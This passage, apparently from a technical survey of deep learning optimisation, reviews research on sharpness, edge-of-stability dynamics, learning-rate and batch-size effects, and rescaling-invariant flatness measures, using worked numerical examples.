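In real networks, Wang and Roberts cut the learning rate to a value low enough for stable training and recorded how far sharpness then rose. A later cut should lead to a lower peak if the spikes had moved the weights somewhere flatter, but to the same peak if they had only held sharpness down temporarily.

In the 2024 experiments on Fashion-MNIST, networks began at a range of large learning rates and switched to η = 0.01 at different epochs. Networks that switched later had a lower maximum sharpness, and larger initial rates lowered it further. Wang and Roberts call this cumulative effect progressive flattening. The ceiling on sharpness cannot explain the effect, because it was 200 for every network after the switch.

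They also tested small convolutional VGG networks with about 48,000 weights on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These runs began at learning rates of 0.086 or more and switched to 0.021 when training accuracy reached 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Again, the networks that spent longer at a large learning rate ended up flatter, and most of them also had higher accuracy on held-out images. The 2025 paper reports the same pattern with mini-batches of 32 images in the first phase, so the flattening does not depend on noise-free gradients.

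The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker than the Fashion-MNIST evidence in one respect. Wang and Roberts measured sharpness on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, when the network reached 99.99% training accuracy. A network that switches at 90% accuracy has less training left than one that switches at 60%, so its sharpness has less time to rise, which could explain part of the difference. The Fashion-MNIST test mostly avoids this problem because it uses the highest sharpness over a long stable phase.

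In the *SANE* experiments (Wang and Roberts, 2023), the peak generally fell as the cut came later, but at η = 0.25 and 0.30 the latest cuts led to higher peaks. Wang and Roberts report that the relationship weakens as the initial learning rate grows, and suggest that the larger rotations at these rates obscure it.

The 2025 paper offers a theorem to explain why repeated spikes should flatten the surroundings. It introduces a quantity U, which measures how far the loss departs from a parabola along the sharpest directions, and assumes that during a spike log U moves up or down at random, with equal probability, by an amount that increases with U. Suppose log U is 5 and each move is 1 plus a tenth of the current value. A move up takes it to 6.5, and a move down from there, now of size 1.65, takes it to 4.85. A move down and then up also ends at 4.85, and two moves down end at 2.15. After two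 moves, log U is therefore lower than at the start in three of the four equally likely cases.

The fourth case, two moves up, ends at 8.15, and the average of the four is still exactly 5. The theorem therefore describes the typical run. The median falls but the average does not, because a few runs end up in much more strongly curved places. The theorem also assumes a random process rather than deriving it from the equations of a network. Wang and Roberts base this assumption on measurements in small networks, which found large fluctuations in these quantities and no consistent drift.

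The paper appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026. In the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Wang says that the rotation of the sharp directions helps to explain why neural networks generalise well. The theorem covers only curvature, so the link to generalisation depends on the accuracy experiments.

### Accuracy beyond the threshold

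For the main comparison, Wang and Roberts trained 235 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and 120 small VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with five random initialisations at each learning rate. All the runs used full batches. Each continued until training accuracy exceeded 99.99%, so a larger learning rate could not do better simply by getting further in the same time.

In both sets of runs, accuracy on held-out images was roughly constant for learning rates below the stability threshold, rose sharply above it, and fell again at very large learning rates. The range of helpful rates spanned almost a factor of ten on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST the range was narrower and the gain smaller. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable because those networks were tested on 1,000 held-out images. The Fashion-MNIST networks were tested on only 200, so a single image changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

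Accuracy starts rising at the stability threshold, which suggests that something about instability itself helps. If the learning rate mattered only through speed, or through some effect that grows smoothly with η, there would be no reason for the rise to start there. Lower curvature is one possible explanation, but instability also raises the loss, moves the weights a long way and changes which sharp directions the network uses.

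Larger networks gave similar gains. Wang and Roberts trained a ResNet20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections, on the full set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ten fixed variants of each image that they had made by cropping and flipping. They also tried cutting the learning rate late in training. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images in per cent:

| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
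|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 83.66 | 85.62 | 86.06 | 86.53 | 86.95 | 87.32 |
| Cut at 98% training accuracy | – | – | 85.57 | 85.90 | 86.66 | 86.92 |
| Cut at 90% training accuracy | – | – | 83.01 | 83.52 | 84.56 | 84.98 |

Without a cut in the learning rate, accuracy rose with every doubling of the rate, by a total of 3.66 points, and more than half of the gain came from the first doubling. At η = 6.4 training diverged. A VGG network trained without the extra image variants improved from 67.09% at η = 0.1 to 73.56% at η = 3.2, with a small dip at 1.6. Wang and Roberts did not compute the stability threshold for these larger networks and chose rates that they expected to be unstable throughout. The results show that accuracy improved with more instability, up to the point of divergence, but they do not show that the gain begins at the threshold.

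Cutting the learning rate lowered the ResNet20's accuracy in every case, by 0.3 to 0.6 points when the cut came at 98% training accuracy and by 2.3 to 3.1 points when it came at 90%. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of progressive flattening, in which the network already has the lasting benefit of early instability by the time of the cut. The results still fit a weaker version, because networks that started at a larger rate did better after the cut. When the cut came at 90%, networks that started at 3.2 were almost two points more accurate than those that started at 0.4. Some of the small VGG networks had gained from a late cut, but only after extremely large initial rates, so the best time to cut seems to depend on the network and the rate.

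Mini-batch noise does not seem to explain the gain from a large learning rate. A common theory treats SGD as a smooth path plus random noise, and predicts that two runs generalise equally well if they have the same ηα², where α scales the noise. The 2025 paper tested this with VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under the theory, a run at η = 0.002 with full noise should match one at η = 0.013 with noise at 0.39 of its normal strength. The run with the larger learning rate and weaker noise generalised better, and the same was true across the rest of the grid of η and α values.

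### Sharpness at a fixed learning rate

In all of these comparisons, sharpness changes along with the learning rate. Wang and Roberts tried to separate the two in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They sorted the small VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of nine that shared a learning rate and differed only in their random initial weights. Within each group, they computed the correlation between the networks' rankings by sharpness and by accuracy.

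Within a group, the correlation between sharpness and accuracy averaged 0.56 for learning rates above the threshold, so the sharper networks tended to be more accurate. For extremely large rates the average was −0.27. If flatness caused the better accuracy, both correlations should have been negative. These signs follow the paper's text, which describes the figures as correlations with accuracy. Wang and Roberts conclude that sharpness can fail to distinguish between models once the learning rate is fixed, and that it may not be a cause of generalisation. Eigenvector rotation predicted accuracy somewhat better. The correlation between eigenvector similarity and accuracy was −0.40 above the threshold, so networks whose eigenvectors had rotated further tended to be more accurate, but it was −0.03 at extremely large rates. Each group had only nine networks, so neither the sharpness result nor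 the rotation result is firm.

Their earlier work had already cast doubt on sharpness as a predictor of generalisation. In *SANE*, they trained 225 networks on Fashion-MNIST, five at each of 45 learning rates, and compared λmax with the loss on held-out images. The correlation was −0.18 for the final networks and −0.26 if they stopped each run early, before the held-out loss began to rise. Across 32 networks on CIFAR-10 it ranged from −0.59 to −0.71, depending on the stopping point and how many layers they included in the Hessian. Flatter networks tended to have a higher held-out loss, the opposite of what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. They also reported that later cuts in the learning rate produced flatter networks without necessarily improving the held-out loss.

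The 2023 and 2024 results may differ because they are based on different measures of performance. Held-out cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy counts only whether each answer is right, so a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The networks, datasets and ranges of learning rates also differed, and Wang and Roberts did not test which of these differences matters.

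Their accuracy gains also do not extend to all training with little noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that, with large batches, a higher learning rate could lower λmax without raising test accuracy.

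## Small batches against large batches

Practitioners usually train with batches of 32 to 512 examples. Batch size, like the learning rate, affects the curvature that training reaches. The best-known evidence for the flat-minima hypothesis comes from comparing batch sizes.

### Sharper minima from larger batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six classification networks with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained each network with batches of 256 examples and, separately, with batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They repeated each experiment from five random starting points and continued every run until the loss stopped improving.

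*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* measures sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Each weight w can move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1) in either direction. Sharpness is 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss. For a network with a loss near zero, a value of 200 therefore means the loss can rise by about 2. The search was approximate, so the true values may be higher.

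| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
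| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave lower test accuracy in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and minima 9 to 220 times sharper. A larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. The MNIST network's minimum became about 170 times sharper and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network's minimum became 9 times sharper and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

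Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. They argued that the error in a small-batch gradient pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, while a large-batch gradient is too accurate to do so. To test this, they saved a copy of a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended up as sharp as networks trained only with large batches, and no more accurate. Later copies ended up flatter and more accurate, which suggests that small-batch training had by then found a wide valley.

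Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis less well. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-100 network became more accurate with large batches (65.9%) than with small ones (63.1%). Its large-batch minimum was still very sharp by their measure, at 271.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

A larger batch also means fewer steps per epoch. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes 196 steps with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights move much less per epoch in the large-batch run.

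Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, adjusted the learning rate for large batches with the linear scaling rule: when the batch size is multiplied by k, the learning rate is also multiplied by k. Suppose k steps on batches of size B, with learning rate η, are replaced by one step on a batch of size kB that contains the same examples. If the gradient hardly changes during the k small steps, they move the weights by about η times the sum of the k batch gradients computed at the starting weights. The large step moves the weights by its learning rate times the average of those gradients, so that learning rate must be kη for the two moves to match.

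They tested the rule on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Every run lasted 90 epochs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (scaled by √32) | 26.22 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (scaled by 32) | 23.74 |

The last result needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. Without it, the validation error was 24.84%. The rule held for batches of 64 up to about 8,192. With larger batches, both validation and training error rose, so Goyal and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation rather than poor generalisation.

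*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) matched small-batch results by scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and training for more epochs. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) attributes the large-batch generalisation gap to too few updates and reports that adjusting their number can remove it. These results weaken the claim that large batches inherently generalise worse, but they concern accuracy and do not test whether curvature affects generalisation.

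### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, offered a theory of why linear scaling works. A mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error with covariance C/B, where B is the batch size and C is the covariance of the single-example gradients. Each step at learning rate η therefore adds noise with covariance η²C/B to the weights. Training for a time t, measured as step count times learning rate, takes t/η steps, over which the noise covariance adds up to tηC/B. This total depends on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

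The theory also connects η/B to curvature. Near a minimum, take a direction with curvature λ and suppose that single-example gradients have variance λ along it. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²λ/B. If ηλ is small, the variance of the displacement settles at η/(2B), which gives an average loss of ηλ/(4B). Summing over all directions gives

average loss = (η/4B) · tr(H)

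At a given loss, a tenfold larger η/B corresponds to a tenfold smaller Hessian trace. The relation does not by itself imply that raising η/B lowers the trace, because the loss could rise instead. Its assumptions also conflict, because Jastrzębski and colleagues take the loss at the minimum to be zero, but then every example has a zero gradient there and the noise that the relation depends on vanishes.

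The experiments support the ratio over a limited range. The team trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000, and kept those that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks with a higher η/B had a lower λmax and better validation accuracy, and settings with the same ratio gave similar accuracy. In a test with a VGG network on CIFAR-10, they either cycled the learning rate at a fixed batch size or cycled the batch size at a fixed learning rate:

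| Schedule | λmax | Training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.17 |
| Cycling learning rate | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.23 |
| Cycling batch size | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.24 |

Cycling the batch size gave the same gain as cycling the learning rate, which suggests that the noise level matters, not just the step length. Flatness and accuracy improved together, so the experiment cannot show whether one caused the other.

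The scaling broke down when the team multiplied η and B by too large a factor, and sooner on a smaller training set. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, concluded from numerical tests that the relationship may hold only in the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered. Wang and Roberts compared learning rates and noise strengths, and their results also contradicted a theory of this kind. Such theories treat training as a continuous path with noise, so they leave out the instability that a large step can cause.

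### What stays at 2/η when batches are small

With small batches, λmax levels off below 2/η, the value it reaches in full-batch training at the same learning rate. Cohen and colleagues noted this in 2021 but left open what "stability" should mean for SGD.

A loss with two weights and two training examples shows why the full-batch Hessian alone does not determine whether small-batch SGD is stable. The first example has loss 100x² and the second has loss 100y², so each has a curvature of 200 along its own weight and none along the other. The average loss is 50x² + 50y², so the full-batch Hessian has a curvature of 100 in both directions. At η = 0.015, a full-batch step multiplies both weights by −0.5 and training converges. A step on the first example alone multiplies x by −2, and a step on the second does the same to y, so SGD with a batch size of 1 diverges. Its limit is η = 0.01, half the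 full-batch limit of 0.02.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, turned this idea into a measure called Batch Sharpness. Let g be the gradient on a random batch and H_b the Hessian of the loss on that same batch. Then

Batch Sharpness = E[gᵀH_b g] / E[‖g‖²]

where E is the average over batches. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along the direction in which that batch moves the weights, and batches with large gradients count for more. In the example it is 200, although λmax is 100.

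A step −ηg changes the loss on its own batch by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_b g. Averaged over batches, this change is negative exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η, which gives the threshold. The paper also proves that if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially, even when λmax is below 2/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. For every network and batch size, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there. λmax then stopped rising, always at a lower level for smaller batches. This level approached the full-batch value once the batches were large enough to resemble the whole dataset. As in the example, λmax is lower because sharp directions differ from batch to batch, and averaging the batches' Hessians flattens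 them.

Changing η or the batch size during training gave the strongest evidence. When η was raised or the batch size cut, the loss spiked and Batch Sharpness returned to 2/η, while λmax fell. λmax had been below both the old and the new threshold throughout, so a limit on λmax could not have caused the spike. Cutting η restarted progressive sharpening, but λmax settled lower than in a run that had used the smaller η from the start. This agrees with the progressive flattening that Wang and Roberts found.

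SGD can also oscillate without a spike, because noise alone makes the weights wobble around a minimum, even in a flat region. Whenever this happens, a ratio similar to Batch Sharpness, but computed with the full-batch Hessian and full-batch gradient norm, is about 2/η. This ratio was near 2/η for most of training, but changing η or the batch size produced large spikes only after Batch Sharpness had reached the threshold.

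The experiments cover image classification without momentum or Adam. Batch Sharpness also has no established link to generalisation, so the account explains why small batches lead to lower λmax but not why they might lead to networks that generalise better.

### How large the gap is

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap between λmax and 2/η. They extended the self-stabilisation theory of Damian and colleagues to mini-batch training. Let x be the size of the swing along the top eigenvector, y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, and ζ the gradient noise along that eigenvector, with variance σ². On average,

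x_new = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β that of the restoring push. Sharpness can stay constant only if the average of x² is 2α/β, the same value as without noise. But each step now adds η²σ² to the average of x². For that average to stay constant, the factor (1 + ηy)² must be below 1, so y must be negative. Solving for a small y gives

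gap = ηβσ²/(4α)

Noise keeps the swings going even when the sharpness is below the threshold. In the two-weight example used earlier for full-batch training, α = 50 and β = 1, and the gradient along x is typically about 2,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 600 lowers the average sharpness at η = 0.01 from 200 to about 182.

The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues tested this on a small tanh network with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. Sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, it was 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the tanh network, the gap fell as B^−1.27, somewhat faster than the predicted B^−1. The size of the gap the formula predicts depends heavily on how one measures α, so the experiments mainly confirm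 the trend.

Two findings of Andreyev and Beneventano are hard to reconcile with the formula. They found no power law between the gap and the batch size, and argued that the level of λmax depends on the whole history of training. They also found that λmax returned to about 2/η when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, even if the noise had the same covariance as SGD's. Only random reweighting of the examples, which varies the Hessian as well as the gradient, reproduced the lower level. The formula accounts for noise only through the variance of the gradient, so it predicts a gap in both cases.

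Work on variational learning, which trains a cloud of networks around a central set of weights, provides a further test. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, used full-batch training but averaged each gradient over N copies of the weights with added Gaussian noise of variance s². For a quadratic loss with one weight at distance m from the minimum, the average loss falls at the next step only if

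λ < (2/η) · m²/(m² + s²/N)

If s²/N equals m², the threshold is half of 2/η. On a small fully connected network and a ResNet-20, sharpness followed this moving threshold. Wider noise or fewer copies led to lower sharpness. On CIFAR-10, the method gave higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent for both networks and for a vision Transformer.

In this experiment, injected noise did lower sharpness, consistent with the formula of Liao and colleagues. Noise in the weights produces gradient noise that is strongest in the sharpest directions. But it also makes the Hessian differ between perturbed copies of the weights, so the experiment does not settle the disagreement. The experiment also does not show that the lower threshold improved accuracy, because the average loss over the perturbed weights rises with the trace of the Hessian, and the method therefore penalises curvature directly as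 well.

### Finding the valley that SGD is in

The threshold accounts describe a limit on curvature, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked when SGD commits to a particular valley. They trained a small network on MNIST with batches of 50 at η = 0.05, copied the weights at chosen moments, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without mini-batch noise, a copy should slide to the bottom of the valley it is in, so its endpoint identifies that valley. This is a more direct version of Keskar and colleagues' experiment with saved networks.

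They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. The later the copy, the flatter its endpoint and the lower its test loss. To tell whether two endpoints were in the same valley, they divided the number of test errors the two networks shared by the number of test images that either misclassified. From a certain moment, which they call the freezing time, all later copies made very similar errors. In most settings, this moment came by the time training accuracy reached 100%.

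The team then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. A larger η/B delayed freezing, with time measured as step count times η, and led to flatter endpoints on average.

A model with two valleys of equal depth explains the delay. Its noise is proportional to curvature, so the weights escape from the sharper valley more easily. With a barrier of 2 between the valleys, curvatures of 1 and 2, and a noise scale (the learning rate times the noise strength) of 0.2, SGD in the model spends 99.5% of its time in the flatter valley. Doubling the noise lowers this to 94.5%, because escape from the flatter valley also becomes easier. At any given point in training, more noise therefore weakens the preference for flatness. But the barrier grows and the valleys flatten as training proceeds, and more noise lets SGD keep moving between them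 for longer. In the model, this second effect is larger, so more noise makes SGD more likely to end up in the flatter valley.

Both valleys in the model are stable, so a bias towards flatness does not require instability. The MNIST experiment does not show how much instability contributed in the real network. Cross-entropy loss also becomes flatter as networks grow more confident, so part of the difference in flatness between endpoints may reflect how far each copy had lowered its loss. The evidence on generalisation is weak, because test accuracy varied little across settings and the reported improvement is in the best of 20 runs.

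### When SGD drifts to sharper minima

In a different model, noise can move SGD towards sharp minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks trained on labels that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, because scaling one layer up and the next one down can leave the output unchanged.

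Earlier theory shows that for small learning rates SGD approximately minimises

L(θ) + (η/4) · E[‖g‖²]

where g is again the gradient on a random batch. Among minima with equal loss, SGD therefore moves to the one where batch gradients fluctuate least. Full-batch training has no such preference, because its gradient is zero at every minimum.

Small fluctuations are not the same as low curvature. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average squared sensitivities of two outputs to the weights, and let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of their label noise. At a minimum under squared-error loss,

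trace of the Hessian = s₁ + s₂

gradient fluctuation = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂

If the two outputs are equally noisy, the quantities are proportional and SGD finds the flattest minimum. If the second output is much noisier, SGD lowers s₂ even if s₁ rises by more.

A two-layer network that copies two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance to two outputs makes the trade concrete. Let the first layer multiply the inputs by 1/a and 1/b, and the second layer multiply the results by a and b. The output is correct for any a and b, and the sensitivities are

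s₁ = 2a² + 1/a² + 1/b²

s₂ = 2b² + 1/a² + 1/b²

The flattest minimum has a = b = 1 and a trace of 8. Now give the labels noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first output and 1 on the second. The fluctuation is smallest at a² = 7.1 and b² = 0.71:

| Minimum | s₁ | s₂ | Gradient fluctuation | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.04 | 8.0 |
| Chosen by SGD | 15.8 | 3.0 | 3.13 | 18.7 |

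SGD slightly lowers the sensitivity of the noisy output but greatly raises that of the quiet one. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the trace is about 18 times its minimum. For networks with many layers and very uneven noise, Xu and colleagues show that the trace exceeds its minimum by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two standard deviations. The final trace does not depend on the starting weights, so SGD increases sharpness from a flat start and reduces it from a sharp one.

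Xu and colleagues checked the mechanism by switching a linear network from SGD to full-batch training partway through, and the sharpening stopped. They also trained fully connected networks, recurrent networks and Transformers on regression and classification tasks, and in all of them more uneven label noise led to a larger Hessian trace. The effect levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, because the networks would have had to train for much longer to reach the sharpest minima.

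These experiments show that the mechanism operates outside linear networks, but its importance in ordinary training depends on the data, because it needs errors that remain at the end of training. If a network with squared-error loss fits every label exactly, each example's gradient is zero and SGD does not favour one such minimum over another. Many of the image networks in earlier experiments came close to fitting every label. A language model cannot predict every next word, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between predictable words such as "the" and less predictable nouns and verbs drives Transformers towards sharper minima. They did not isolate this cause in a full-scale language model.

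The model also assumes a very small learning rate, so it omits the 2/η limit on sharpness, which would rule out its "arbitrarily sharp" minima. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large learning rates might suppress the drift completely. Uneven noise could then determine which way the weights drift along a set of equally good minima, while the learning rate and batch size limit how sharp those minima can be.

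The drift does not affect generalisation in the linear model. All of the model's minima multiply the input by the same overall matrix, so the minimum with trace 18.7 gives the same predictions on new data as the one with trace 8.

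## Rescaling a network's weights to change its curvature

Like the linear networks that Xu and colleagues studied, ordinary nonlinear networks have minima that give the same predictions but differ greatly in curvature. Because a ReLU unit outputs either its input or zero, relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to make a network's sharpness as large as they liked. The rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original, so a measure that gives the two different values depends partly on something irrelevant to test error.

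### Two minima with the same outputs

Take the network f(x) = a·relu(bx) and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. While b is positive, the loss is

L = (ab − 1)²/2

At every pair of weights with ab = 1, the loss is zero and the network computes relu(x). The Hessian there has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The sharpness λmax is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). It has no upper limit along this curve of minima but cannot fall below 2.

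At η = 0.1, gradient descent is stable only at minima with curvature below 2/η = 20, so it is stable at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Each step multiplies the error by about 0.8 near (1, 1) and by about −9 near (10, 0.1). A larger learning rate can therefore rule out sharp minima without changing what the trained network computes.

Training that leaves a sharp minimum may not reach a flatter one. From (10, 0.101) at η = 0.1, the weight b turns negative at the third step. The unit then outputs zero and has zero gradient, so training stops with a loss of 0.5. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses a more general version of this problem without the ReLU. It proves that gradient descent converges from almost every starting point to a minimum with a² + b² ≤ 2/η, provided that η is at most 1/3 and at most 4/(a² + b² + 4), where a and b in the second limit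 are the starting weights. From (10, 0.101) that limit is about 0.038, almost twice the stability threshold of 0.02. At η = 0.03 the theorem guarantees a final sharpness of at most 67, and the run ends at about 8, with ab = 1 again.

### Other measures that rescaling defeats

In a larger network, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the other by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the other's by α². Dinh and colleagues show that this can make λmax, and with it the trace, arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. Counting sharp directions has the same problem. In a deep network, shrinking every layer except the smallest and enlarging that one to compensate can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large, where r is the rank of the Hessian and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

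The original definition of flatness, the size of the low-error region, fails in the opposite way. Dinh and colleagues prove that this region has infinite volume around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so by this definition all the minima are equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip around the curve ab = 1, which narrows so slowly as a grows that its area is infinite. In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) uses essentially the same loss to show the simplest case of the problem and concludes that the field still has no agreed definition of flatness.

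Measuring the worst loss within a fixed distance ρ of the weights is no more reliable. One can shrink the first layer until its norm is ρ and enlarge the next by the same factor. A step of length ρ can then set the first layer to zero, which makes the network ignore its input. The worst loss in the neighbourhood is therefore at least as high as that of the best constant prediction, however well the original network generalises. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for sharpness measured only within a random subset of directions.

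Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. They accept that the flatter minima found in practice tend to generalise better, but argue that the usual definitions of flatness cannot explain why. Huang and Deng repeat the objection to simple sharpness measures in their 2026 review.

### Whether training reaches such weights

One reply is that training rarely arrives at badly unbalanced weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of different layers constant in networks with linear or ReLU units. In the two-weight example this difference is a² − b², and the sharpness at a minimum is √((a² − b²)² + 4). Gradient flow from (0.1, 0.2) keeps the difference at −0.03 and ends at a sharpness of 2.0002. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with a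 difference of 99.99, so the first weight would have to start close to 10 or larger. Gradient descent with moderate step sizes shrinks the difference, as in Wang and Roberts's two-weight example. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) also reports that gradient descent and SGD tend to converge to balanced solutions.

This reply works well for networks that start from similar small weights and differ only in learning rate. It is weaker for networks whose starting weights differ in scale, because the balance between their layers can differ for reasons unrelated to the functions they compute.

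Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replies that the same objection would apply to gradients, which rescaling also changes. For the same small output error, the gradient at (10, 0.1) is about seven times as long as at (1, 1). Gradient descent works anyway, and nobody rescales a network halfway through training. But gradient descent only needs a direction that lowers the loss, whereas a predictor of test error has to give comparable values for different networks.

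A third reply, made in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020), is that rescaling whole layers can make any flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it leaves the ratio of curvatures within a layer unchanged. This argument is incomplete, since rescaling single units changes some of those ratios. Still, the lower limit of 2 in the example depends on the function, not on the choice of weights, which suggests looking for a measure that rescaling does not change.

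### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, found such a measure by comparing each perturbation with the size of the weight it changes. In its most common form, adaptive sharpness is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w), subject to √(Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

A weight of 10 may therefore move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight example, write the perturbation as (aε₁, bε₂). The constraint becomes ε₁² + ε₂² ≤ ρ², and the loss after the move is

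(ab(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) − 1)²/2

Adaptive sharpness depends on a and b only through their product ab, so for any given radius it is the same at every minimum. With an adaptive radius of ρ = 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With an ordinary radius of 0.1, it can rise by 0.011 at (1, 1) and by 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

For small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian. The rescaling multiplies the entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, all four entries become 1 at both points, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both.

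The general proof uses the same idea. If multiplying the weights by certain factors leaves the outputs unchanged, the same factors stretch the region of allowed perturbations. Each perturbed network in the old region then has a counterpart in the new one with identical outputs, so the worst loss is the same in both regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this covers the main rescalings in modern networks, including those possible with batch normalisation and attention layers.

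The box that Keskar and colleagues used in their batch-size experiments partly makes this correction, since its width is proportional to |w| + 1. The added 1 lets small weights move further, relative to their size, than large ones. In the two-weight example, the worst rise in loss within the box is about nine times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), even though both settings compute the same function. The difference in λmax is fiftyfold. Invariance is only a minimum requirement, and how well adaptive sharpness predicts test error is an empirical question.

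### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a measure of flatness from an explanation of why flatness might help generalisation. If a layer with weight matrix w receives features φ, then w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ for any matrix A, so a proportional change Aφ in the features has the same effect on the layer's output as a proportional change wA in the weights. A network whose loss barely rises when its weights change in this way therefore also tolerates inputs whose features differ slightly from those of the training examples.

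For a layer with a single output unit, relative flatness is the squared length of the weight vector times the trace of the layer's Hessian. (With several output units, the formula also has terms for each pair of units.) Lower values mean a flatter minimum. For the weight a in the two-weight network, relative flatness is a²b², which is 1 at both minima. If relative flatness is κ and there are m features, random perturbations of relative size δ raise the loss at a minimum by about δ²κ/(2m) on average.

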